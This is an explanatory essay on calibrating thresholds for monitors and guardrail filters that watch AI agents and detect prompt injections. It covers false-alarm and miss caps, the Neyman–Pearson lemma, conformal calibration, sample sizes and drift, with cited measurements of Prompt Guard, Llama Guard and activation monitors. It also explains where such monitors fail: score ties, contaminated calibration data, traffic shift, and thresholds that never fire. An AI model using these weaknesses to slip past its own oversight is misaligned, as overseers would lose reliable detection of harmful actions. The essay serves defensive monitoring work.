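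In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out which test catches the most at a given false-alarm rate. Write f₀(x) for the density of score x among harmless items and f₁(x) for its density among harmful ones. The likelihood ratio, f₁(x)/f₀(x), measures how much more common the score is among harmful items. According to the lemma, no rule with a false-alarm rate of at most α catches more than the rule that flags every item whose likelihood ratio exceeds a constant k, where k makes the false-alarm rate exactly α. (If many items tie at k, the rule flags some of them at random.)

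The cap α limits the share of harmless items that can be flagged. Flagging a band of scores uses up part of α equal to the share of all harmless items that fall in that band, and it catches the share of all harmful items that fall there. The best plan is to flag the bands with the highest ratio of harmful share to harmless share first, and to stop when α is used up.

The proof is short. The likelihood-ratio rule flags exactly those scores where f₁ − k·f₀ is positive, so no other rule can collect a larger total of f₁ − k·f₀ over the scores it flags. That total equals the catch rate minus k times the false-alarm rate. If the likelihood-ratio rule has error rates F and M, and any other rule has F′ and M′, then

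(1 − M) − kF ≥ (1 − M′) − kF′

The inequality implies that if the other rule has no more false alarms (F′ ≤ F), its catch rate is no higher, and if it has no more misses (M′ ≤ M), its false-alarm rate is no lower. So the same family of rules is best under either cap, and only the value of k differs. This is why Tong and colleagues can let users decide which error to call type I.

Operators normally put the threshold on the monitor's score. This is equivalent to putting it on the likelihood ratio only if the ratio rises with the score, which it might not. If a monitor gives its highest scores mostly to harmless security tests, for example, the company would do better to let those through and flag the range of scores just below. This is why Ray's curve of the best attainable error rates covers every decision based on the score, not only thresholds.

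Ray also concludes that no wrapper or combination of rules that uses the same information can beat that curve, though better information can. Letting the monitor read more of the transcript cannot make the best possible test worse, although a particular monitor may use the extra context badly. Adding monitors can also help, but in one of Ray's comparisons, averaging the scores of three monitors raised the AUC only from 0.814, for the best of the three, to 0.839.

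### One monitor under both caps

Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0, harmful scores follow one with mean d, and both have standard deviation 1. The larger d is, the better the monitor separates the two. Tong and colleagues use the same distributions, with d = 2, in a simulation. The likelihood ratio at score x is exp(dx − d²/2), which rises with x, so a threshold on the score is the best possible rule.

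If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, the error rates at threshold t are

F(t) = 1 − Φ(t) and M(t) = Φ(t − d)

When d = 2, the AUC is about 0.92. One percent of harmless scores lie above 2.33, so a 1% false-alarm cap puts the threshold there. That is 0.33 above the average harmful score, so the monitor catches only 37% of harmful actions.

Capping misses at 1% requires a threshold of −0.33, which is 2.33 below the average harmful score. The threshold is also below the average harmless score, so the monitor flags 63% of harmless work.

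With d = 3, the monitor has an AUC of about 0.98. It catches 75% of harmful actions under the false-alarm cap and flags 25% of harmless ones under the miss cap. The next table applies these rates to the company's 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful.

| Separation | Cap | Threshold | Harmful actions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 2 | False alarms at 1% | 2.33 | 3.7 | 1,000 |
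| d = 2 | Misses at 1% | −0.33 | 9.9 | 62,800 |
| d = 3 | False alarms at 1% | 2.33 | 7.5 | 1,000 |
| d = 3 | Misses at 1% | 0.67 | 9.9 | 25,000 |

The company has 20 reviewers, but at 50 audits each, it would need about 1,256 to meet the miss cap with the weaker monitor and 500 with the better one.

If it adopts the miss cap anyway and its reviewers open 1,000 of the 62,800 flags at random each day, they will find a harmful action about once every six days. Without a monitor, reviewing 1,000 random actions a day would turn one up every ten days. Under the false-alarm cap, the same reviewers using the same monitor would review 3.7 harmful actions a day. They could match that under the miss cap by opening the highest-scoring flags first, but then they would be reviewing the same actions as under the false-alarm cap.

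A guardrail filter doesn't need the reviewers. With d = 2, though, it would block nearly two-thirds of the agents' legitimate work.

Most of these extra false alarms come from eliminating the last few misses. The likelihood ratio at the threshold is the slope of the ROC curve there. With d = 2, the slope is about 14 at a threshold of 2.33, so allowing slightly more false alarms raises the catch rate by about 14 times as much as the false-alarm rate. At a threshold of −0.33, the slope is about 1/14. If the company accepted a miss rate of 5% instead of 1%, it would miss 0.4 more harmful actions a day and have about 26,700 fewer false alarms.

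### When both caps can hold

A monitor can meet both caps if some threshold t satisfies F(t) ≤ α and M(t) ≤ β. On the ROC plot, the curve must reach the region where the false-alarm rate is at most α and the catch rate is at least 1 − β. An operator can check this by applying either rule and comparing the other error with its cap. With d = 2, capping misses at 1% gives a false-alarm rate of 63%, so no threshold keeps both errors at or below 1%.

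For the normal curves, let z(α) be the score that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. The false-alarm cap requires t ≥ z(α), and the miss cap requires t ≤ d − z(β). Some threshold meets both conditions only if

d ≥ z(α) + z(β)

If both caps are 1%, d must be at least 2.326 + 2.326, or about 4.65. At exactly that separation, only one threshold meets both caps. With d = 5, any threshold between 2.33 and 2.67 meets them.

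| False-alarm cap | Miss cap | Smallest d | AUC at that d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.9650 |
| 10% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.9807 |
| 5% | 5% | 3.29 | 0.9900 |
| 1% | 10% | 3.61 | 0.9946 |
| 1% | 5% | 3.97 | 0.9975 |
| 1% | 1% | 4.65 | 0.9995 |

The base rate doesn't appear in this condition, though it helped to set the company's 1% false-alarm cap.

### Why the AUC doesn't answer the question

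The last column of the table holds only for two normal curves with equal spread. For other score distributions, the AUC is a much weaker indicator of whether a monitor can meet two caps.

The AUC is the catch rate averaged over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. A company with a 1% cap uses only the leftmost hundredth of the curve, which can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC. Half of the averaged range covers thresholds that flag more than half of all harmless work.

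The AUC sometimes shows whether a monitor can meet two 1% caps. If its curve reaches the corner for those caps, its catch rate is at least 99% over the remaining 99% of the horizontal axis, so its AUC is at least 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801. If the curve doesn't reach the corner, then for more than 1% of harmful items, at least 1% of harmless items score as high or higher. Without ties, that puts the AUC below 1 − 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.9999. An AUC below 0.9801 therefore means the monitor can't meet both caps, an AUC of 0.9999 or more means it can, and anything between leaves the question open.

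Real filters fall in that gap. The model card for Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* compares three small classifiers that detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. The last column below shows what the catch rate would be for two normal curves with the same AUC.

| Filter | AUC | Measured catch rate at 1% false alarms | Catch rate for normal curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 79% |
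| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 91% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 96% |

The normal curves are close for the two newer filters but badly wrong for the old one. An AUC of 0.987 means that, on average, 1.3% of harmless prompts outscore an attack. With false alarms capped at 1%, the filter catches an attack only if no more than 1% of harmless prompts outscore it, so most attacks could narrowly miss the threshold even though the filter ranks them above nearly all harmless prompts.

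Meta attributes the improvement to a new training objective, which makes the filter reliably give its highest scores to prompts that resemble known injections. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report the same catch rates, which they measured at 1% false alarms to keep the effect on ordinary use small. However, they give the larger new filter an AUC of 0.98 instead of 0.998. If 0.98 is right, the new filter has a lower AUC than a predecessor that catches about a fifth as many attacks at the same cap. Both publications use Meta's private test set, so outsiders can't check which figure is correct.

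The AUC can also mislead a developer who is choosing how to train a monitor. Gao trained a monitor that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, this time specifically to do well at false-alarm rates of up to 10%. The AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for a 10% cap, the catch rate rose from 78% to 81% and the actual false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This is poor evidence for the training method, because Gao had already seen the test results and a similar attempt for a 5% cap reduced the catch rate from 72% to 57%. But it shows that a monitor with a lower AUC can perform better at the threshold a developer will use.

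Similar discrepancies occur when misses are capped. Ray tested two sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5 as monitors on 60 hand-written tool calls. The smaller had an AUC of 0.92 and the larger 0.98, the same as in the examples with d = 2 and d = 3. Set to miss at most 10% of harmful calls, they missed 6.9% and 6.4% on average. The smaller one blocked 58% of harmless calls, compared with about 30% under the normal curves at the same miss rate. The larger one blocked 3%, compared with about 7%. Ray's figures are rough because they are averages over 400 random splits of a tiny dataset, but the normal curves clearly can't replace measurement.

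### The operating points of a deployed filter

An operating point is one pair of false-alarm and catch rates. Ray measured two operating points for Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-safety classifier, using its verdict of safe or unsafe. On the hand-written tool calls, it caught 85% of the violations and blocked 9% of the harmless actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents, it caught 54% of the injected tasks and blocked 10% of the users' own tasks.

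The false-alarm rate hardly changed, but the miss rate rose from 15% to 46%. Ray's explanation is that Meta built the filter around categories of harmful content, which only partly cover violations of an agent's rules. For example, sending money to the wrong person needn't involve any offensive or dangerous text.

Part of the fall may come from how the test was set up. Ray gave the filter 97 user requests and 35 injected instructions as bare text, without the conversation or tool output in which an agent would have seen them. Some of the injected instructions look harmless unless one knows they came from an untrusted source. The sample is also small, so catching 19 of 35 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere between about 38% and 70%.

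An operator who has only these verdicts, without a score, can meet a different cap only by overriding some of them at random. To bring false alarms on the AgentDojo tasks down to 1%, the operator could act on one in ten flags, chosen at random, which would lower the catch rate to about 5%. To bring misses down to 1%, the operator would have to block about 98% of the tasks the filter marks safe, leaving about 98% of all harmless tasks blocked. Neither option is practical, so an operator who wants to switch caps needs access to a score or a different filter.

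Ray proposes that developers state their targets as operating points. For example, a monitor might be required to miss at most 5% of a named kind of violation while blocking at most 10% of harmless actions. This again caps both errors, and Llama Guard 3's verdicts fail the requirement on both test sets. Developers would also know which part of the curve to improve, whereas they could get closer to a target AUC by improving the monitor at thresholds that the operator will never use.

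Even a well-measured operating point can change once the filter starts blocking. The lemma assumes that the harmless and harmful items stay the same at every threshold, but an agent whose action is blocked may try something else. Ray ran an agent on 389 pairs of a user task and an attack, with and without a filter. The filter stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with it. Random variation between runs could account for some of those five. Still, a company that moves from a false-alarm cap to a miss cap will block far more actions, and would have to rerun its agents at the new threshold to learn how they respond.

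## How is a monitor calibrated to a cap on false alarms?

We compared the two caps as if the company knew how its monitor scores harmless and harmful work. In practice, the company has only a sample of scored examples, and a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless examples in the sample may flag 2% of next month's harmless work. Calibrating a monitor to a false-alarm cap means setting the threshold high enough to allow for that difference. This requires only harmless examples, because the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless work that the monitor flags. Because calibration doesn't use harmful examples, it can't guarantee any catch rate.

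### Calibrated probabilities and calibrated thresholds

"Calibrated" has two meanings here, and a monitor can satisfy either without the other. A monitor's scores are calibrated probabilities if, for example, 70% of the items that score 0.7 are harmful. A threshold is calibrated to a cap if it keeps the false-alarm rate within that cap.

Calibrated probabilities depend on the base rate. If a developer calibrates a monitor on a benchmark in which half the items are harmful, a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of harm on that benchmark. At the company with the coding agents, where one action in 10,000 is harmful, an action with the same score would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of being harmful. The false-alarm rate at a threshold of 0.7 would be the same in both places, as long as harmless items had the same distribution of scores.

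An operator who reviews a fixed number of items doesn't need the monitor's scores to be probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) points out that the choice of which items to review depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves it unchanged. If the company squared every score between 0 and 1, its reviewers would open the same 1,000 actions. A fixed threshold would also flag the same actions if the company squared the threshold along with the scores. An operator who weighs the chance of harm against the cost of each review does need probabilities.

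Developers often correct a monitor's probabilities after training. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds behind each score by a constant, and isotonic regression replaces the scores with a rising step function fitted to labelled data. If a harmless item scores above a harmful one, neither method can move it below, so neither makes the monitor better at telling the two apart.

### A fixed threshold or the top k items

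The company could skip the threshold and audit the k highest-scoring actions each day, with k = 1,000. This never exceeds the audit budget, however much the traffic changes, and it needs no calibration set.

But the company has to collect a day's actions before it can rank them, so this doesn't work for a guardrail filter, which must decide at once. Whether reviewers see an action also depends on what else happened that day. If one faulty agent produces 2,000 harmful actions, they can fill most of the top 1,000 and push out another agent's single harmful action. A fixed threshold would have flagged that single action, although the action might then have waited in the backlog.

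The company can combine the two by calibrating a threshold to the long-run workload and having reviewers open the highest-scoring flags first.

### Choosing the threshold from harmless examples

The obvious method is to set the threshold at the score that 5% of the harmless examples exceed. Tong and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 examples, about half of them harmless. Only about half of the resulting thresholds kept the true false-alarm rate below 5%. A sample is as likely to contain too few high scores as too many, and having too few makes the threshold too low. Cross-validation, which averages the error rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

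Their alternative is the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, which works with any monitor that produces a score. The operator chooses the cap α and a small probability δ, often 5%, with which the true false-alarm rate may exceed it. The steps are then:

1. Set aside n independent harmless items that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each position k in the list, calculate v(k), the largest possible chance that a threshold at the kth score breaks the cap.
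4. Put the threshold at the lowest position for which v(k) is at most δ, and flag only items that score strictly higher.

The formula for the third step is

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. To see where it comes from, let q be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless items exceed. A threshold breaks the cap only if it lies below q. The kth-lowest calibration score lies below q only if at least k of the n scores do, and each does so with probability 1 − α. The sum is the binomial probability of at least k such scores. It doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution.

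The safest position is the highest score in the sample, where k = n and v(n) = (1 − α)^n. If even that exceeds δ, the sample is too small for any threshold to qualify. The smallest usable sample is therefore

n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, this gives 29 harmless items for a 10% cap, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or roughly three divided by the cap. (In their discussion, Tong and colleagues give 45 for a 10% cap at 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% cap at 90%. The formula gives these two numbers the other way round.)

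With the minimum sample of 299 items for a 1% cap, the company has to set the threshold at the highest score in the sample. The false-alarm rate will then average only 0.33%, leaving about two-thirds of the audit budget unused. The next table shows how more data reduces this waste, using the normal curves with d = 3 from the earlier example. If the company knew the distributions exactly, it could catch 75%.

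| Harmless items | Calibration scores above the threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Median catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 66% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 0.70% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 73% |

An operator with too few examples can instead assume a shape for the distribution. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2020) does this for rare diseases, including in a lung-cancer dataset with only 31 patients of the rarer type, when a 5% cap would otherwise require 59. If the measurements follow normal distributions with a common covariance, a threshold calculated from the estimated means and covariance needs no minimum sample. This assumption is risky for a monitor with a tight cap, because the right threshold depends on the few highest harmless scores. The same assumption failed badly for Meta's first Prompt Guard.

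### A guarantee that holds on average

Conformal risk control is a less demanding method. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use it to decide when to raise an alarm while a language model is still writing. In terms of a suspicion score, the operator chooses the lowest threshold t that satisfies

[n/(n + 1)] × F̂(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where F̂(t) is the share of the n harmless calibration items that score above t. (Their scores measure safety, so their alarms go off below the threshold and they look for the highest one that qualifies.) Since n × F̂(t) is the number of calibration items flagged, the left side equals that number plus one, divided by n + 1. The formula counts the next harmless item as a false alarm in advance, which provides a small margin.

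This method needs only 19 harmless items for a 5% cap, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. It assumes exchangeability but does not require independence. However, it keeps the false-alarm rate within the cap only on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, and an operator normally draws just one. With 99 independent examples and a 1% cap, the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% is 0.99^99, or about 37%, and the chance that it exceeds 2% is about 14%. If the rate does exceed 2%, the company's reviewers would receive more than 2,000 flags a day but have time for only 1,000.

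More data reduces the size of the overshoot more than its frequency. With 10,000 examples, the false alarm rate would still exceed 1% almost half the time, but it would exceed 1.2% less than one time in twenty. A company with that many examples might reasonably accept the average guarantee, since its daily workload varies by more than that anyway. With only a few hundred examples, the umbrella algorithm is safer.

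Schirmer and colleagues compared conformal risk control with a high-probability method, which requires an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate to stay within the cap. They tested both on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral 7B, which solved 26%. A separate model scored each step, and an alarm at any step of a correct solution counted as one false alarm.

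Both methods' guarantees held across ten runs, and conformal risk control caught more wrong solutions because it leaves less margin. The comparison also included two versions of e-valuator, a more complex monitor that treats the sequence of scores as accumulating evidence. One version exceeded its cap on Mistral's solutions at targets of 5% and 10%. The e-valuators caught more wrong solutions overall, but the simple thresholds raised alarms earlier, after about half of the solution.

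False alarms also stayed within the caps on two collections of harmful interactions with language models, but catch rates varied widely. With a classifier trained to spot harm in unfinished text of the same kind, the monitors caught nearly all unsafe outputs. With Llama Guard scoring conversations between a chatbot and hired attackers, they caught fewer than 80%. When Mistral did mathematics, with false alarms capped near 30%, replacing the separate scoring model with Mistral's own confidence in its words reduced the catch rate from over 90% to about 50%.

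These experiments confirm that the procedures work when calibration and test data come from the same source. They provide less evidence about tight audit budgets, because the caps in the comparison of scoring models ranged from 5% to 50%.

### Coarse and tied scores

A threshold can only separate scores that differ. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to rate how likely thousands of emails were to be phishing. Claude gave only 11 distinct scores and GPT-4o only 10, while BERT, a small language model the researchers had trained on the task, gave 1,176.

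They then tried to cap false alarms at 1%. The ordinary method chose a threshold using a validation set. The conformal method compared each new email with 2,000 legitimate calibration emails and flagged it only if at most 19 of them scored as high or higher, because 19 plus one is just under 1% of 2,001. The table gives the results on 7,991 test emails, about half of them phishing or spam.

| Scorer | False alarms, ordinary method | Catch rate, ordinary method | False alarms, conformal method | Catch rate, conformal method |
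|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression changed nothing for Claude or GPT-4o. Temperature scaling replaces the 11 values with 11 others in the same order, so the threshold still falls between the same two neighbours.

The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for chance to explain why the ordinary method reached 4.0% with Claude. Either those emails differed from the test emails, or the method set the threshold at a tied score and flagged every email with that score. The umbrella algorithm prevents the second problem by flagging only emails that score strictly above the threshold. Gao uses the same rule and shows that the guarantee then still holds when scores tie, but is more conservative.

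This caution can lower the catch rate. GPT-4o gave so many legitimate emails the same score that no threshold produced a false-alarm rate between 0.1% and 1.5%, so under a 1% cap the operator had to settle for 0.1%. An operator can spread the scores out by running the monitor several times with some randomness and averaging the results. Averaging three runs gave GPT-4o 105 distinct scores and raised its catch rate to 73.2%, with 0.5% false alarms. A single random run produced 33 distinct scores but had a catch rate of only 28.5%, so having more distinct scores doesn't help by itself.

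The operator could also break ties at random. This raised GPT-4o's catch rate to 80.0% with 1.1% false alarms, but 17.2% of the verdicts then depended on chance. Random tie-breaking may be acceptable for choosing which items to audit, as Gulati and Wunder do when scores tie at the budget cutoff. It is harder to defend when a filter blocks one user's email but lets through another user's email with the same score.

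Scores with many decimal places can cause the same trouble. Karne found that gpt-oss-safeguard, a monitor that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict, gave scores that clustered just below 1. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate was within a hundred-millionth of 1. Between 17% and 25% of verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne took a majority vote over three runs.

### Harmful items in the harmless sample

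Operators usually take their "harmless" sample from past traffic in which nobody noticed a problem, so they seldom know that every item in it is harmless. If the sample contains an unnoticed attack and the monitor gives it a high score, the attack pushes the threshold up.

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using the normal curves at d = 2, a 5% cap and a sample in which 15% of the items are mislabeled. The wrong labels raise the threshold from 1.64 to 2.52. This reduces the true false-alarm rate to 0.6%, but it also reduces the catch rate from 64% to 30%.

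How far the company's catch rate falls depends on how the share of undetected harmful actions in its logs compares with the cap. If the logs contain ten such actions in 100,000, the effect on a 1% cap is negligible. If the company calibrates on the day when one faulty agent produced 2,000 harmful actions, and nobody has noticed them, the better monitor's catch rate on later days falls from 75% to about 45%. The monitor would also raise only about 90 false alarms a day, leaving reviewers with unused time. A false-alarm rate far below the cap is a useful warning that something may have pushed the threshold up.

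Yao and colleagues correct for mislabelled items by lowering the threshold so that it flags more of the contaminated sample. Their method requires a contamination estimate that is certain not to be too high. With estimates that were correct on average, the method no longer reliably kept false alarms under the cap, because an overestimate lowers the threshold too far.

The company can fix this more directly by having reviewers examine the highest-scoring items and remove the harmful ones, since only the highest scores determine the threshold. But the reviewers must keep harmless items that look suspicious, because such items will appear in future traffic too, and leaving them out makes the threshold too low. Karne's harmless prompts may have this flaw, since they exclude conversations that the dataset marks as toxic, some of which were presumably harmless.

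### One example per alarm unit

The calibration examples must use the same unit as the alarms, whether single actions or whole tasks. If a flag on any action makes reviewers read the entire task, the company should take the highest score from each harmless task and apply the procedure to those scores. This accounts for the repeated chances for a false alarm within a task, without assuming that the task's actions are independent.

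It also reduces the sample. Three thousand actions from 30 tasks provide 30 independent units, which is enough for a 10% cap but not for a 5% cap. The company needs 299 harmless tasks for a 1% cap, however many actions each contains.

### When the traffic changes

Karne took the thresholds at which the seven monitors flag 1% of WildChat and applied them to harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. The monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of these prompts. With 10,000 calibration prompts, sampling error is far too small to explain the increase. The two collections differ in obvious ways. English prompts make up 46% of the WildChat set and 79% of the LMSYS set, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contain markers for removed personal information.

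An operator who planned for 1,000 flags a day would receive 2,000 to 3,600 after a change of this kind. Recalibrating on the new traffic would restore the cap, but the monitor would miss more harmful requests. Karne tested the monitors on 344 harmful requests that a language model refuses when they are worded bluntly but answers when they are worded more softly. The monitor WildGuard missed 177 of the softer versions with its threshold set on WildChat and 258 with its threshold set on LMSYS. In the other direction, thresholds that flag 1% of LMSYS flag only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat, which leaves at least half the budget unused.

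The shift was smaller in the email study. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT to a 1% cap on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, its false alarm rate was 2.1%. With the collections swapped, GPT-4o's rate was 1.7%. Claude's rate stayed below 1% in both directions.

If the distribution of harmless items changes, the false-alarm rate can exceed the cap by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. The bound rarely helps, because even a modest distance of 5% would allow a false-alarm rate of 6% under a 1% cap.

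The company can see most of this drift. When harm is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so drift that doubles the number of flags shows up within days. Reviewers can't tell from the number alone whether the cause is a new kind of harmless work or a burst of attacks, but they can after opening a few dozen flags. Bista and colleagues advise collecting fresh harmless examples and recalibrating after any change to the monitor's model or instructions. It makes sense to do the same when the company replaces the monitored agents.

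### An audit of four activation monitors

Gao checked how well calibrated thresholds work for monitors that read a language model's internal activations. The audit covers four settings:

- whether a user's request concerns a high-stakes situation
- whether a model will refuse a request
- whether an agent will carry out an instruction hidden in a tool's output, tested on AgentDojo
- whether an agent will fail at a task in a web browser, tested on ST-WebAgentBench

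In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that used only visible text, one that used activations and one that combined them. The thresholds were fixed before testing and had to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. A monitor also had to catch at least 80% of the target cases under both caps. The table shows the combined monitors. "Harmless units" are the independent calibration units without the target behaviour.

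| Setting | Harmless units | AUC | Catch rate, 5% cap | Actual false alarms, 5% cap | Catch rate, 10% cap | Actual false alarms, 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

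None of the monitors reached 80% under both caps, for different reasons. On high-stakes requests, the monitor had an AUC of 0.957 but caught only 64% under the 5% cap, partly because the calibration set was small. With 69 units, the threshold had to be set at the highest harmless score, and the monitor used less than a seventh of its false-alarm allowance. Using activations still helped, since the text-only monitor caught only 38%.

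Refusals had a larger calibration set, so more data would have helped less. For the monitor that used activations alone, Gao also tried a threshold at 5% without the safety margin, and it caught only 75%. Under the 10% cap, removing the margin raised the catch rate from 78% to 81%, but it also raised false alarms from 8.7% to 11.4%, exceeding the cap. Some requests in the refusal test had also appeared in the training data, but the combined monitor caught about the same share of refusals (71%) among the 762 requests that had not.

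On AgentDojo, the calibration set was large enough, but the threshold for a 10% cap produced false alarms on 18.7% of harmless test units with the activations-only monitor and 20.0% with the combined monitor. Gao calculates that if calibration and test units had come from the same distribution, there would have been about a 0.2% chance of a rate of 18.7% or more. The tasks come from several simulated workplaces, and the test tasks differed from the calibration tasks. The false alarm rate also varied by workplace. Under the 5% cap, the text-only monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of harmless units overall but on 14.3% of those in the simulated Slack workspace.

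ST-WebAgentBench provided 23 independent harmless units, but a 10% cap requires 29 and a 5% cap requires 59. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitors raised no alarms. A dashboard showing a 0% false-alarm rate would make these monitors look perfect, although they were effectively switched off.

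## How is a filter calibrated to a cap on misses?

An operator can calibrate a guardrail filter to a miss cap with the same methods used to calibrate a monitor to a false-alarm cap. The operator runs the calculation on harmful examples instead of harmless ones, and takes the threshold from the lowest scores instead of the highest. Harmful examples are much harder to get, though, and the guarantee covers only future harm that resembles them.

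### The same formulas with harmful examples

The operator chooses the highest threshold at which conformal risk control keeps misses within the cap, because a higher threshold blocks less harmless work. The sample sizes are the same as for false alarms. For a guarantee that holds on average, the operator needs at least 1/β − 1 harmful examples for a miss cap of β, or 99 for a 1% cap. To be 95% confident that one particular threshold meets a 1% cap, the operator needs 299 harmful examples, and the filter must catch all of them.

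Neither calculation uses harmless examples. *CRC-Screen* (2026), which calibrates a filter for hazardous DNA orders, computes the miss rate over hazards alone because a harmless sequence can't be a miss. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) caps the misses of a camera-based fire alarm and cites earlier work that did the same for warning systems in robotics.

Schirmer and colleagues knew of no earlier tool for monitoring language models that guaranteed a miss rate. In an appendix, they recalibrated their monitors using only wrong math solutions, and misses stayed within the cap. False alarms were high when the cap was tight, and higher for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Mistral 7B.

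They note that Claude gets more solutions right, but that alone can't explain the difference, because the false-alarm rate is a share of the correct solutions, however many there are. Claude's mistakes may be harder for the scoring model to spot. Claude also gets only 10% of the problems wrong, compared with Mistral's 74%, so the same number of problems yields fewer wrong solutions to calibrate on, which makes the threshold more cautious.

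### Finding enough harmful examples

At the company with the coding agents, reviewers who audit 1,000 random actions a day find one harmful action every ten days on average. The last column below shows how long they would need to collect a calibration set this way, assuming they recognize every harmful action they open.

| Miss cap | Harmful examples, average guarantee | Harmful examples, 95% confidence | Random auditing for 95% confidence |
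|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 10 months |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 1.6 years |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 8 years |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 82 years |

Collecting harmful examples from the monitor's own flags would be much faster. Under a 1% false-alarm cap, the better of the two monitors in the earlier example (d = 3) catches 7.5 harmful actions a day, so reviewers would have 299 within six weeks. But all of them would score above the current threshold of 2.33, because reviewers see only flagged actions. Anyone calibrating on these examples would certify a threshold of at least 2.33 as missing under 1% of harmful actions, when it actually misses at least 25%.

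Operators therefore calibrate on attacks written by testers or collected in benchmarks, which may differ from future attacks. Google DeepMind's probe missed 2.4% of disguised jailbreaks. An operator who had calibrated it only on those could have had a valid certificate for a 5% cap on misses and still missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories.

*CRC-Screen* tests for this problem using whole biological families that were absent from calibration. Exchangeability then fails, and the guaranteed limit grows by a term for the total variation distance between the old hazards and the new ones. For the two kinds of attack on Google DeepMind's probe, that distance is at least 39 percentage points, because their miss rates differ by that much, so a limit of 5% would become at least 44%. An operator also can't measure the distance to a kind of attack that nobody has seen.

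For the kinds it does know, the company could calibrate a threshold on each and use the lowest. The cap would then hold, on average, for any mixture of those kinds. With four kinds and a 1% cap, this takes 99 examples of each, and the kind that is hardest to detect determines the false-alarm rate.

Small samples also raise the false-alarm rate. Because the normal curves are symmetric, subtracting the earlier catch rates under a false-alarm cap from 100% gives the false-alarm rates under an equal miss cap. With d = 3, the company would have a false-alarm rate of 25% under a 1% miss cap if it knew the score distributions exactly. With 299 harmful examples and 95% confidence, the median false-alarm rate is 43%. It falls to 34% with 1,000 examples and 27% with 10,000.

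With the minimum of 299 examples, the single lowest score sets the threshold, so one harmless item mislabelled as harmful can make the filter block most traffic. Larger samples have the same problem if labelling errors are common. Yao and colleagues' example of mislabelled items can be reversed to show this. With d = 2, a 5% miss cap and a "harmful" sample in which 15% of the items are really harmless, the false-alarm rate rises from 36% to 70%, while the true miss rate is only 0.6%. As with harmless samples, the remedy is for people to check the examples that set the threshold, which here are the lowest-scoring ones, while keeping real attacks that only look innocent.

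### When the filter blocks everything

If an operator has too few harmful examples, no score in the sample can serve as the threshold. The only rule certain to meet the cap on misses is then to block everything, which users will at least notice. The opposite happened in Gao's audit, where too few harmless examples left monitors that never raised an alarm.

Ray tested 23 language models and dedicated guardrail models as monitors on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 35 injected instructions. Ray split the items in half 500 times, each time setting each monitor's threshold on one half and measuring its errors on the other. With misses capped at 5%, all 23 monitors blocked everything.

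That result follows from the sample size alone, as Ray also explains. Half of 35 is 17 or 18 harmful instructions, and a 5% cap on misses requires at least 19. With n harmful examples and a miss cap of β, the rule ranks the harmful scores from lowest to highest and puts the threshold at position (n + 1) × β, rounded down. With 17 examples this is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, and with 18 it is 0.95, so both round down to zero and no score qualifies as the threshold. Even a perfect monitor would have blocked everything, so the result is no evidence that the monitors are bad. Three more injected instructions would have given each half 19, enough to set a threshold.

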